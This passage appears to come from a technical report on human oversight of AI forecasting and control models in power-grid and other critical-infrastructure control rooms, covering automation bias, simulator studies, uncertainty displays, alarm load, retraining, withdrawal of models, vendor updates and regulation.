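The decision table in the previous section helps only if operators act on it. An operator may use a forecast that the table rules out, or ignore a sound one after too many false warnings. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called these problems misuse (relying on automation too much) and disuse (relying on it too little).

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

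People who over-rely on a system can make errors of omission, failing to act because the system gave no warning, or errors of commission, following wrong advice despite evidence against it. Both are forms of automation bias. Suppose a temperature feed is stuck at −5°C. An operator who trusts the forecast because there is no alarm makes an error of omission. If the operator hears that it is −12°C outside and still orders the reserve the model recommends, that is an error of commission.

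A system's design can encourage misuse or disuse. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists overstating what automation can do as a cause of misuse, and installing unreliable automation as a cause of disuse.

Operators may also ignore good advice because it is awkward to use. Train dispatchers at DB InfraGO, which runs Germany's rail network, received a computer assistant's recommendations in a separate window. They had to read each one, find the trains on the main control screen and telephone a signal setter. According to *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (2025), recommendations therefore went unused, especially in stressful periods with many conflicts between trains. In the proposed redesign, dispatchers would accept or reject the advice on the main screen, and the system would forward accepted advice to the signal setter.

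Engineers can plan for partial compliance. *Deploying Robust Decision Support Systems for Transit Headway Control* (2025) describes a model that advises drivers how long to wait so that vehicles stay evenly spaced. In the training simulations, drivers waited for a random 50 to 100% of the advised time, so an instruction to wait two minutes produced an average wait of 90 seconds. Real drivers who complied fully would wait a third longer than that average.

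Overall accuracy is a poor measure of over-reliance. Signal detection theory separates how well people distinguish good advice from bad (d′) from how reluctant they are to reject any advice (c):

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)].

Here H is the share of wrong forecasts an operator rejects, F is the share of correct forecasts they reject, and Z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses these measures to compare ways of presenting AI advice to 290 members of the public. Suppose two operators each review 1,000 forecasts, ten of them wrong.

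| Operator | Wrong forecasts rejected | Correct forecasts rejected | Right decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 of 10 | 198 of 990 | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| B | 5 of 10 | 46 of 990 | 95% | 1.68 | 0.84 |

Operators A and B are equally good at telling right forecasts from wrong ones, but B trusts the model more. If each rejection leads to a $2,000 check and each missed error costs $100,000, as in ordinary weather, both operators' decisions cost the utility about $600,000. At the storm costs used earlier ($10,000 per check and $2 million per missed error), A's decisions cost about $6 million and B's about $10.5 million.

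### Why a human check may not be independent

Suppose a model's forecasts are wrong 2% of the time and a forecaster working alone would catch 80% of the errors. The forecaster would then miss errors in 0.4% of forecasts. If the forecaster sees the model's answer first and catches only 30% of the errors, that share would rise to 1.4%. Under the cost rule, a $2,000 check would then be worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 6.7%, instead of 2.5%.

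Adam Stein of the Breakthrough Institute, a US think tank, argues that nuclear safety reviewers who routinely see AI output before forming their own judgement gradually change how they review, and that they find this change hard to notice. His claim is not an experimental result, but simulator studies at Halden in Norway found a related problem among people.

Nuclear crews in these studies had a shift technical advisor to give an independent view. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators, the link between technology and crew roles* (Bye, 2020) reports that advisors helped in some circumstances but did not improve crews' general performance. A plausible reason is that supervisors gave them tasks, so they worked as ordinary team members. Advisors seemed to have a better overview when they watched the crew on video from another room.

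A utility could ask a forecaster to write down an estimate at 3:45, using an independent temperature source, before the model's forecast appears at 4:00. If the forecaster's and the model's errors are independent, with standard deviations of 200 MW and 150 MW, the gap between the two estimates has a standard deviation of 250 MW. A gap above 500 MW would occur by chance on about 5% of evenings, so it would be a reasonable trigger for a closer look before reserve orders close at 4:30.

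### Experiments in simulated control rooms

Another Halden study tested computerised procedures, which mark each step with a green tick if the plant meets the required condition and a red cross if it does not. The researchers made some marks wrong. Operators without licences noticed the false red crosses but missed the false green ticks. This may be because a false cross interrupts the work, while a false tick lets it continue.

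In a follow-up at a nuclear plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything, and the researchers did not see the same problem. The plant's operating rules required this checking, and the crew had trained in it. Bye gives no participant numbers or error rates for either study, so the size of the difference is unknown. Such checking also takes effort, and Bye cites separate research in which confirmation tasks in computerised procedures increased the shift supervisor's workload.

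Morey, Rayo and Woods ran a much larger experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, described in Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten patients' data and rated their concern from 0 to 10. Accurate AI predictions improved performance by 50 to 60%. When the predictions were most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, which presumably means participants became more worried about stable patients than about emergencies. Almost all participants were students, so the result may not apply to experienced staff.

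In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used a simulated formaldehyde plant to test an AI assistant that detected faults early and listed recovery steps. The 92 participants were mostly chemical engineering master's students, with some staff who knew the process. In two simpler scenarios, people with the assistant reacted and recovered faster than a similar group without it. In the hardest scenario, which flooded participants with alarms, the assistant did not significantly reduce errors. The comparison did not measure whether people could notice bad advice.

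Results from novices sometimes carry over to experts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ran three large experiments on common control-room tasks with novices, then supported the findings by testing formerly licensed operators in a full-scale simulator. The Halden results are a reason to be careful about applying novice results to experts, though, because training in a plant's own working rules seems to have changed how people responded to the same kind of error.

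Grid operators already use some AI advice. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI advisory tools in a grid control room. The tool offers several plans for relieving overloaded lines, and the operators choose and carry out the actions. Operators can compare the plans, but all of them may depend on the same wrong forecast.

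The European project AI4REALNET, which runs until March 2027, is developing tests of AI assistance for electricity, rail and air traffic control. By September 2025 it had defined 62 performance measures and 12 test scenarios, with procedures for measuring operators' workload and trust, according to CORDIS's progress report, *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. The report contains no results from operators. Bessa (2026), in *AINETUS*, describes a plan to combine the project's software at RTE, the French grid operator, in April 2026. One component predicts when an AI agent is about to fail.

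### Ways of showing uncertainty

Suppose a utility has 350 MW of reserve and a demand forecast of 9,200 MW, with a 90% interval of ±600 MW and normally distributed errors centred on zero. The control room could show the uncertainty in four ways.

| Display | What the operator sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 8,600 to 9,800 MW | The operator has to work out the chance of a shortage |
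| Probability | 17% chance of a shortage | The figure looks exact even if the error estimate is poor |
| Traffic light | Amber | One colour covers very different risks |
| Refusal | No forecast, use the fallback | The operator gets no estimate of the likely error |

Under the decision table, amber would cover intervals from ±280 to ±680 MW. With the ordinary reserve, the chance of a shortage rises from 2% to 20% across that range. The probability is easier to use in the cost rule, while the interval is more useful for deciding how much reserve to add.

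The Halden ticks and crosses resemble a two-colour traffic light, and a wrong tick was more dangerous than a wrong cross. The nursing experiment displayed predictions as percentages with a solid red bar, and participants followed even bad predictions. Neither display protected people when the underlying assessment was wrong. Withholding the prediction removes the wrong number, but the result then depends on the fallback.

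Operators could also see where methods disagree. *Technical solutions for human monitoring and control in automated drilling operations*, from Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, raises the need to detect and flag when systems with different data or models reach different assessments. In the storm example from the previous section, the screen could show the model's 9,200 MW beside the similar-day method's 9,600 MW.

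Assuming from theory that a display will work is risky. Jamieson and Skraaning write that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies, human factors models were of little use for predicting performance. A utility can instead test displays on its own operators by replaying past hours, assigning the displays at random, and counting how many wrong forecasts the operators reject with each display.

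The share of wrong advice in such a test can affect the result. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 clinicians worked with a simulated system that was right 75% of the time. The researchers told them that it could make mistakes but not how often. An operator who sees one wrong forecast in four will probably become more suspicious than one who sees one in a hundred. A utility that includes many errors in its test to save time may therefore overestimate how well its operators will catch rare ones.

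### Whether explanations help people catch wrong advice

In the nursing experiment, some participants saw notes on the relevant patient data beside the prediction. The notes had very little effect, even when they did not support the prediction. Rayo said the red bar "swept everything else away". This is evidence against the usual argument for explanations, that an operator who sees the reasons for a recommendation can notice when they are bad.

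Professional air traffic controllers used explanations to find faults. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked them to think aloud while watching two computer agents direct simulated traffic. One agent, Hawk, follows rules, and the other, Falcon, optimises plans for many aircraft together. The display explained each decision by marking the aircraft that limited it, and also showed Falcon's plans.

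At one point Hawk treated an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was closing on it at 12 knots. That narrows the gap by only one nautical mile every five minutes, and the controllers judged Hawk too cautious. They found Falcon's plans informative but harder to interpret. They trusted an agent less when it repeated a mistake. These findings are preliminary and come from people who were watching traffic, not controlling it. Procter and colleagues did not measure how often explanations helped controllers reject wrong instructions.

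Other experiments have measured a benefit from transparency. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues) found that showing people more about how a system works helped them use it more accurately. Letting them choose how much to see brought no further gain. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) found benefits for automation of individual components, but a third experiment did not reproduce them for automation that carried out procedures.

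The results may be mixed because some explanations are easier to check than others. Air traffic controllers could compare Hawk's choice with the aircraft's speeds and positions. A demand forecast might come with the explanation "cold weather adds 1,400 MW", which sounds reasonable even if the temperature feed has stopped updating. Such an explanation could make the operator more confident without providing any new evidence. "Temperature −5.0°C, unchanged for 70 minutes" would be more useful, because the operator could see the fault and check another thermometer.

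### Alarm load

Warnings help only if operators have time to read them. ISA-18.2, an alarm standard for the process industries, treats an average of about six alarms an hour per operator as likely to be acceptable and about twelve as the most an operator can manage. It defines a flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* gives 1,000 alarms an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, as an example of an alarm flood in a grid control room. Even if ten operators shared them equally, each would receive 100 an hour, about eight times the manageable rate.

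Model warnings add to this load. In the earlier storm example, five models each had 24 forecasts rejected in a day. If every rejection raised an alarm, one operator would receive five an hour, which is close to the acceptable limit even without equipment alarms. Operators may also have learned to ignore drift alarms already, because most of them can be false in mild weather, as the earlier calculation showed.

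If one frozen temperature feed makes all five models fail, a single message naming the feed could replace their separate warnings. Ranking alarms by importance may also help. In the hardest scenario of the formaldehyde experiment, participants with prioritised alarms made fewer errors than those without (p = 0.034). But Amazu and colleagues made 31 statistical comparisons between those two groups, so one or two could pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

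Poorly connected systems can create extra work even when they don't add alarms. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) reports that research in the Netherlands found automatic train operation increased traffic controllers' workload because its information did not match their existing systems and procedures.

### Keeping manual skills

CIGRE warned that people who rely on learned models may gradually lose their own understanding of the grid. A similar concern applies to new nuclear plants. The American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear* describes a shift from manual control to monitoring, diagnosis and handling exceptions, which requires different operator training.

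Suppose a utility has five shift crews and rejects its model's evening forecast ten times a year. Each crew then makes a manual forecast about twice a year, often in bad weather. If the crew on duty also made a manual forecast every week, before seeing the model's, each crew would practise about ten more times a year. The utility would also have a record of the crews' errors, and a steady increase in those errors on similar days would be a sign of fading skill.

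To prepare for a storm, crews need simulator exercises in which the model is missing or gives a believable wrong answer, as well as weekly practice in ordinary weather. *Interpersonal trust, institutional trust and trust in technology in Air Traffic Control* (2026) recommends protecting air traffic controllers' expertise and training them in what computer agents do well and badly.

Another possible remedy is adaptive automation, which changes the division of work between people and machines as conditions change. A review for the NRC found that it generally improved performance and operators' understanding of the automation. In limited research, it also helped them recognise and recover from automation failures.

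### Whether a person should make the final decision

A person may know something the model's inputs leave out. During the French lockdown, EDF's experts corrected demand forecasts by hand. Before Winter Storm Elliott, PJM's staff adjusted the demand forecast, closing about a fifth of the gap to actual demand. In the nursing experiment, neither the people nor the algorithm did better in every case, so each could sometimes correct the other.

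Teamwork may matter most when conditions are unusual. In a Halden study of a complex simulated accident, crews rated higher for thinking together reached a diagnosis faster, with a correlation of −0.60 between rating and diagnosis time. In a standard accident, the correlation was 0.01. This doesn't prove that better teamwork caused the faster diagnoses, but it suggests routine exercises are a poor test of how a crew will handle an unfamiliar problem.

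Relying on a human check is hardest to justify when there is little time. The final cascade of the Iberian blackout took about 78 seconds. At 1,000 alarms an hour, about 22 would arrive in that time. An operator could hardly read them all, let alone compare a model's advice with an independent calculation.

Having operators present is not enough if they can't regain control. Skraaning describes the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as cases where automation worked as designed but received unreliable input and became uncontrollable. The interaction between the crew and the automation then broke down. A learned controller with a faulty sensor could put control room operators in a similar position.

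For fast decisions, people can help more by setting the limits for an automatic monitor in advance and deciding beforehand when the learned controller may run. In the water-tank example, engineers can calculate the 400-cubic-metre switching point without time pressure, and the monitor can then act on it immediately. For the evening reserve, a forecaster has half an hour, which is enough time for a real check.

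A utility can find out whether operators have time to catch a bad recommendation by giving them wrong ones in a simulator and timing how long they take to reject them. If one operator in ten needs more than four minutes and the decision is due in two, the utility shouldn't count human approval as a safeguard, even if the law requires that approval.

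## Changing, withdrawing and answering for a deployed model

If operators can't catch a model's errors in time, the utility has to change the model or stop using it. Both choices carry risks. A retrained model may perform worse in storms than the version it replaces, and if the model is withdrawn, the utility has to rely on the fallback for weeks instead of a single evening.

### When to retrain

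An outcome monitor can show that forecasts have become less accurate, but the right response depends on the cause.

| Cause of the errors | Response |
|---|---|
| A temperature feed has frozen | Repair the feed and leave the model alone |
| Rooftop solar has grown | Add solar capacity and sunlight to the inputs, then retrain |
| A lockdown has begun | Correct the forecasts temporarily and keep the old version for later |
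| A power line is out for a month | Adapt the surrogate to the new layout or use a conventional solver |
| The weather forecast was wrong | Leave the demand model alone |

Retraining would make the first problem worse. If the feed showed −5°C while the true temperature was −12°C, the model would learn that customers use far more power at −5°C than they do.

Some events can trigger a review before errors appear. CISA's joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), describes model drift as a loss of accuracy when a model receives data unlike its training data, and adds that changes to a production process can affect performance. A utility can therefore review a model whenever it replaces a sensor, changes a tariff or connects a very large customer.

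### How retraining can make a model worse

Data from an abnormal period can distort later forecasts. Suppose a model trains on three years of electricity demand, and a lockdown cut demand by 10% in one spring. If nothing in the inputs identifies the lockdown, the model learns roughly the average of the three springs. When normal spring demand of 9,000 MW returns, the forecast is about 300 MW too low. Engineers can exclude the lockdown data from training or mark it with an extra input.

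Power cuts distort the data less obviously, because meters record only the demand that was met. Suppose customers want 10,000 MW at −12°C, but the model forecasts 9,200 MW and the operator has only 9,400 MW of generation available. The operator cuts off 600 MW of demand, and the meters record 9,400 MW. A model retrained on that figure will forecast 600 MW too little in the next cold spell, which could cause another shortage. Excluding those hours would remove some of the few records of severe cold, so it is better to add an estimate of the missing demand to the metered figure. The hours just after reconnection also need care, because many heaters start at once and push demand above its usual level.

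Feedback shift can also distort the records, as when the water company in the earlier example lowered the pressure where its model predicted bursts. Maintenance models have the same problem, because a bearing that crews replace after a warning has no chance to fail. If crews inspect the old bearings and find serious damage, engineers can record those warnings as correct before retraining.

Retraining can also erase what a model learned about rare conditions. For a utility that trains on the most recent three years of data, Winter Storm Elliott dropped out of the training data in December 2025. The utility could keep storm records in the training data permanently, but 60 storm hours are only 0.2% of three years of data. Giving each of those hours ten times the normal weight would raise their share to about 2.2%. Old storms may still mislead the model if many households have since installed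 heat pumps, unless the number of heat pumps is one of its inputs.

### Adapting a stability model to a changed grid

Neural networks can lose accuracy under old conditions even when the utility keeps the old data. When engineers fine-tune a model, they continue training it on new examples. This changes the parameters to fit those examples, and nothing keeps the model accurate on the old ones.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Domain Adaptation for Power System Transient Stability Assessment*, tested a way to avoid this. Transient stability is the ability of a grid's generators to stay in step after a sudden fault. The researchers' model uses half a second of voltage data from around the time of the fault to classify the case as stable or unstable. They trained it on simulated faults, changed the grid, and measured the model's accuracy before and after updating it.

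| Test network | Change | Accuracy before the change | After the change, no update | After the change, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39-bus | One bus and its three lines disconnected | 98.2% | 88.9% | 97.8% |
| 39-bus | All demand raised to 130% of normal | 98.2% | 89.5% | 97.9% |
| 162-bus | Layout changed by three outages | 98.6% | 83.9% | 98.5% |
| Nordic | Layout changed by two outages | 98.0% | 81.9% | 97.8% |

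The update uses domain adaptation, which adjusts a model trained under one set of conditions to work under another. When operators notice that the grid has changed, engineers simulate several hundred faults under the new conditions. A program then trains the model on old and new cases together, minimising

L = L_old + L_new + λD.

L_old and L_new measure the classification errors on the old and new cases. D measures how much the model's representations of the two groups differ, and λ sets the weight of D. Each training batch has 170 old cases and 30 new ones, which helps the model retain what it learned about the old conditions. Reducing D brings the representations of new stable cases closer to those of old stable cases, and does the same for unstable cases, so the model can apply what it learned from the old cases to the new ones.

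D is an extension of MMD, the measure for comparing groups of records described earlier. The usual version scores the similarity of two cases a distance r apart as

exp(−r² / 2σ²),

where σ sets the scale. With σ = 1, the score is 0.0003 at a distance of 4 and practically zero at 6, so it barely distinguishes between extreme cases. Severe faults produce many such cases. Yang and colleagues therefore add a second score,

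(1 + r²/ν)^(−(ν + 1)/2),

which falls more slowly. With ν = 1, it is 0.059 at a distance of 4 and 0.027 at 6. This refinement made only a small difference. Without it, accuracy on the 39-bus network with the disconnected bus was 97.4% instead of 97.8%.

The paper reports an accuracy gain of 0.5 to 5% over other ways of updating the model. The gain over not updating it was 8 to 16 percentage points. The next table compares updates for the disconnected bus. The accuracy figures are for updates with 800 new cases, and the last two columns show what each method needed to reach 96% accuracy.

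| Update method | Accuracy | New cases needed for 96% | Total time for 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model trained only on new cases | 93.3% | 8,600 | 8.3 hours |
| Fine-tuning the old model | 95.4% | 1,030 | 61 minutes |
| Best of the other adaptation methods | 97.3% | 685 | 44 minutes |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 97.8% | 645 | 41 minutes |

Fine-tuning steadily lost accuracy on the original conditions as it improved on the new ones. The adapted model stayed above 97.5% on both.

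Simulating the new cases took more than 90% of the 41 minutes, at about 3.5 seconds each. In 41 minutes, a conventional program could simulate about 700 faults directly. After an unexpected outage, an operator with fewer than 700 faults to check might as well skip the update and simulate them directly. The method is more useful for a long outage, or for a planned one that engineers can prepare for.

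All the data came from simulations, and Yang and colleagues leave the gap between simulated and measured conditions to future work. The update also depends on someone noticing the change, and a new protection setting at a data centre is harder to notice than a line outage.

### Comparing the new version with the old one

Better average accuracy doesn't justify replacing a model, because the new version may still do worse in rare conditions. If the new version is more accurate in ordinary weather but less accurate in severe cold, a utility could keep the old version for the cold, or reject the new one until engineers find out what went wrong.

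Running both versions on the same days makes the comparison much quicker. Suppose the size of each version's daily error has a standard deviation of 100 MW, and the two versions' errors have a correlation of 0.9 because the same days are hard for both. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of

100 × √(2 × (1 − 0.9)) ≈ 45 MW.

The utility needs about 36 days of data for an average improvement of 15 MW to be twice its standard error, if the days are independent. If it tested the versions in separate periods, it would need about 356 days for each version.

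If engineers try 20 new versions of a model and choose the one with the lowest error on five past storms, some of its advantage will be luck. They can reduce this problem by reserving one storm for the final check, though a single storm provides little evidence.

CISA and its partners recommend testing an AI system first on separate test equipment, then on more realistic equipment outside live operation, and only then in the live system. A model that retrains every day, like ERCOT's forecasting tools, can't go through weeks of trials for each version. An automatic test could instead run each day's version on a fixed set of past cases, including storms, and keep the previous version if the errors exceed a limit. A model trained on ten mild days will do badly on a storm anyway, so the limit has to allow for that. If every version fails the storm cases, the utility needs a separate model for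 storms.

### Withdrawing a model and returning it to service

The operator on duty decides whether to reject a single forecast. When a model is withdrawn, nobody uses its forecasts until the utility has approved its return. CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for example when performance or safety falls too low, but give no figures.

A fixed error limit can remove a model at the wrong time. If a utility withdraws its model whenever the error exceeds 4%, it will do so in a storm that raises the model's error to 5%, even if the fallback's error is 7%. Comparing the model with the fallback avoids this. The utility might withdraw the model if the fallback was more accurate on at least nine of the last ten evenings. If the two methods were equally good and the evenings independent, the chance of this at any one check would be

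(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 1.1%.

That rule is too slow for a dangerous fault. If a surrogate proposes settings that would overload a line and the physical check misses them, the utility should withdraw the surrogate at once. The shift supervisor needs the authority and the means to do this at night without calling the vendor.

The utility can then use the fallback or restore an earlier version. CISA and its partners recommend keeping a backup of a known good state. For a learned model, the backup has to include the programs that prepare its inputs, since an old model may not work correctly with data in a new format. Restoring an earlier version can also bring back the errors that led the utility to replace it, such as midday errors caused by growth in rooftop solar.

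Other programs may rely on the withdrawn model. For example, a demand forecast might feed both the reserve calculation and an OPF surrogate, and the surrogate's inputs would change as soon as the fallback took over. The guidance recommends keeping an inventory of AI systems and the components that depend on them, and including ways to bypass or replace the AI in existing safety and incident plans.

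Before the model returns to service, engineers should explain the failure and show that the corrected version handles the data that caused it. The model can then run beside the fallback without anyone using its forecasts. The utility might require it to be more accurate than the fallback on nine out of ten evenings, which would stop a borderline model from going in and out of service every few days. The trial evenings should resemble the ones that caused the withdrawal, so a spring trial isn't enough after a failure in severe cold.

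Finding the cause requires records. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) thinks most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. CISA and its partners recommend logging all of a system's inputs and outputs with timestamps. For a learned model, it also makes sense to log the version, any filled-in values and the operator's decision. Storage is no obstacle, since an hourly forecast with 100 inputs uses fewer than a million input values a year.

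### Vendor updates that nobody records

A utility can follow all these steps and still run an untested version if its vendor changes the model. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes several ways this can happen. A vendor may switch on a new feature in a product that the utility approved two years ago, or a model update may change the recommendation on an operator's screen. Neither change necessarily goes through the utility's change-approval process.

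The article argues that such an update can leave the baseline under CIP-010 unchanged. CIP-010 is NERC's cyber security standard for managing changes to important grid computer systems, and the baseline is each system's recorded configuration. In version 4 of the standard, it consists of the operating system or firmware, the installed software and its version, the open network ports and the security patches. This definition supports the argument in some cases, because these items can stay the same if the model runs on the vendor's own computers or the vendor replaces a parameter file without changing the software's version number. An update that changes the version number of installed software would alter the baseline, and the utility would have to authorise and document it.

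Even then, the tests CIP-010 requires concern security controls, so a new version could pass them all and still forecast 800 MW too little in a cold spell. Many forecasting tools may also fall outside the standard. Ampyx Cyber acknowledges that not every AI tool belongs in a programme under NERC's security standards, but argues that each one should be in the utility's inventory. The recent incidents it cites all happened outside the utility sector, so they don't show how often vendors' updates cause problems in control rooms.

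A utility can detect many silent updates by storing 200 past inputs with the model's answers and rerunning the inputs every night. If a model that isn't supposed to change gives a different answer, someone has changed it or the software around it. The stored inputs should include storms and unusual network layouts, because an update might change only the answers for those cases. For a model that keeps learning, some change is normal, so the utility has to set a limit on how much its answers can change.

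The joint guidance recommends that vendors tell customers when they find signs that an AI system can give improper advice. It also recommends that operators seek contract terms that let them disable AI features, and ask whether a product can work without a constant internet connection. A vendor might see no such signs in a routine update, so a utility would benefit from a contract that also requires notice of every model change, time to test it, and the right to stay on the old version.

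### What official texts ask for

The joint guidance covers most of the work described here and also advises operators to set safe limits for equipment. However, its advice is voluntary, and it gives no method for deciding how much evidence is enough. Its advice to keep updating models with new data is sensible for gradual changes, but updating on records from power cuts or successful repairs could cause the errors described above.

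The agencies point out that most international technical standards for AI are designed for office and business computing rather than for systems that control physical equipment. AI systems may also fail to meet the strict safety standards that already apply to such equipment.

NERC's white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations has no legal force, unlike NERC's reliability standards. According to the American Public Power Association, the paper describes a large amount of research and many new products as the grid becomes more complex.

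The European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers must keep these systems appropriately accurate and robust throughout their life and state their accuracy in the instructions. If a system keeps learning in use, its supplier must also limit the risk that biased outputs affect its later inputs, which is one form of feedback shift. Operators must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk.

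The Act's definition of a safety component limits which systems these duties cover. Its introductory text describes these components as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure. A demand forecast used to buy electricity would probably fall outside the category, although a large error could contribute to a shortage. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for this category, so utilities need to confirm which date applies to them.

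### New York's inquiry

On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission gave electric, gas and water companies 60 days to list every use of AI in their operations and disclose their policies for it, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The commission will compare those policies with commonly accepted frameworks for managing AI. The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) adds that companies must state whether each model is generative AI or a more traditional learned model.

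The order covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, which includes ordinary demand forecasting. This breadth is useful because an inquiry limited to chatbots would have missed most of the models that affect grid operation. It also means the same list will include very different tools, from outage prediction to the New York Power Authority's use of AI to find overgrown vegetation in drone data.

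The first stage of the inquiry, which Utility Dive calls an audit, relies on the companies' own descriptions. The commission's list of concerns includes "functional brittleness", which is close to distribution shift. But a list of uses and policies doesn't show whether a model works in a storm, and a company could describe an excellent testing policy without reporting its model's errors on a cold holiday. The commission could learn much more by asking for each model's operating envelope, its errors in the worst hours of the past year, the date of its last change and its fallback.

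### Whether existing duties are enough

Grid operators already have to keep the system within its limits, whichever tool they use. If a bad forecast contributes to a power cut, regulators can investigate it without a special rule for AI, as they did after Winter Storm Elliott. Such a rule could also lead some utilities to keep using older similar-day forecasts, even where these were less accurate, if only learned forecasts had to pass a difficult test.

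Relying on general duties is a weak approach because the worst conditions are rare. A model could have a serious fault for years before a storm exposed it, and customers would bear much of the cost. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), argues that US infrastructure is adopting AI faster than it is developing safeguards. The paper compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on security problems that they still struggle with. It calls for safeguards soon, before reversing course becomes too difficult or expensive.

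Pendleton and colleagues also point out that AI depends on the infrastructure it helps to run, because data centres need power, water and communications. General duties have to cover this gap too. If a utility's forecasting model runs in a distant data centre, a large power cut could take the model and any fallback in the same data centre offline just when the utility is trying to restore supply.

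The internet comparison supports early action but offers little guidance on what a rule should require. The requirement that planners validate their physical system models at least every 24 months is a closer precedent. It concerns a model's validity, so it would make sense whether engineers had written the model from physics or fitted it to data. Regulators could extend the same idea to learned models that affect reserve, contingency screening or control.

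A duty to keep each forecast, record every model change and report errors in abnormal hours would be easier to justify than a fixed accuracy limit. It would cost little, apply equally to learned models and older methods, and give regulators the evidence they now lack for deciding whether stricter rules are necessary. The industry has no common standard for forecast accuracy, and a single limit would be too loose for mild days or too strict for storms.
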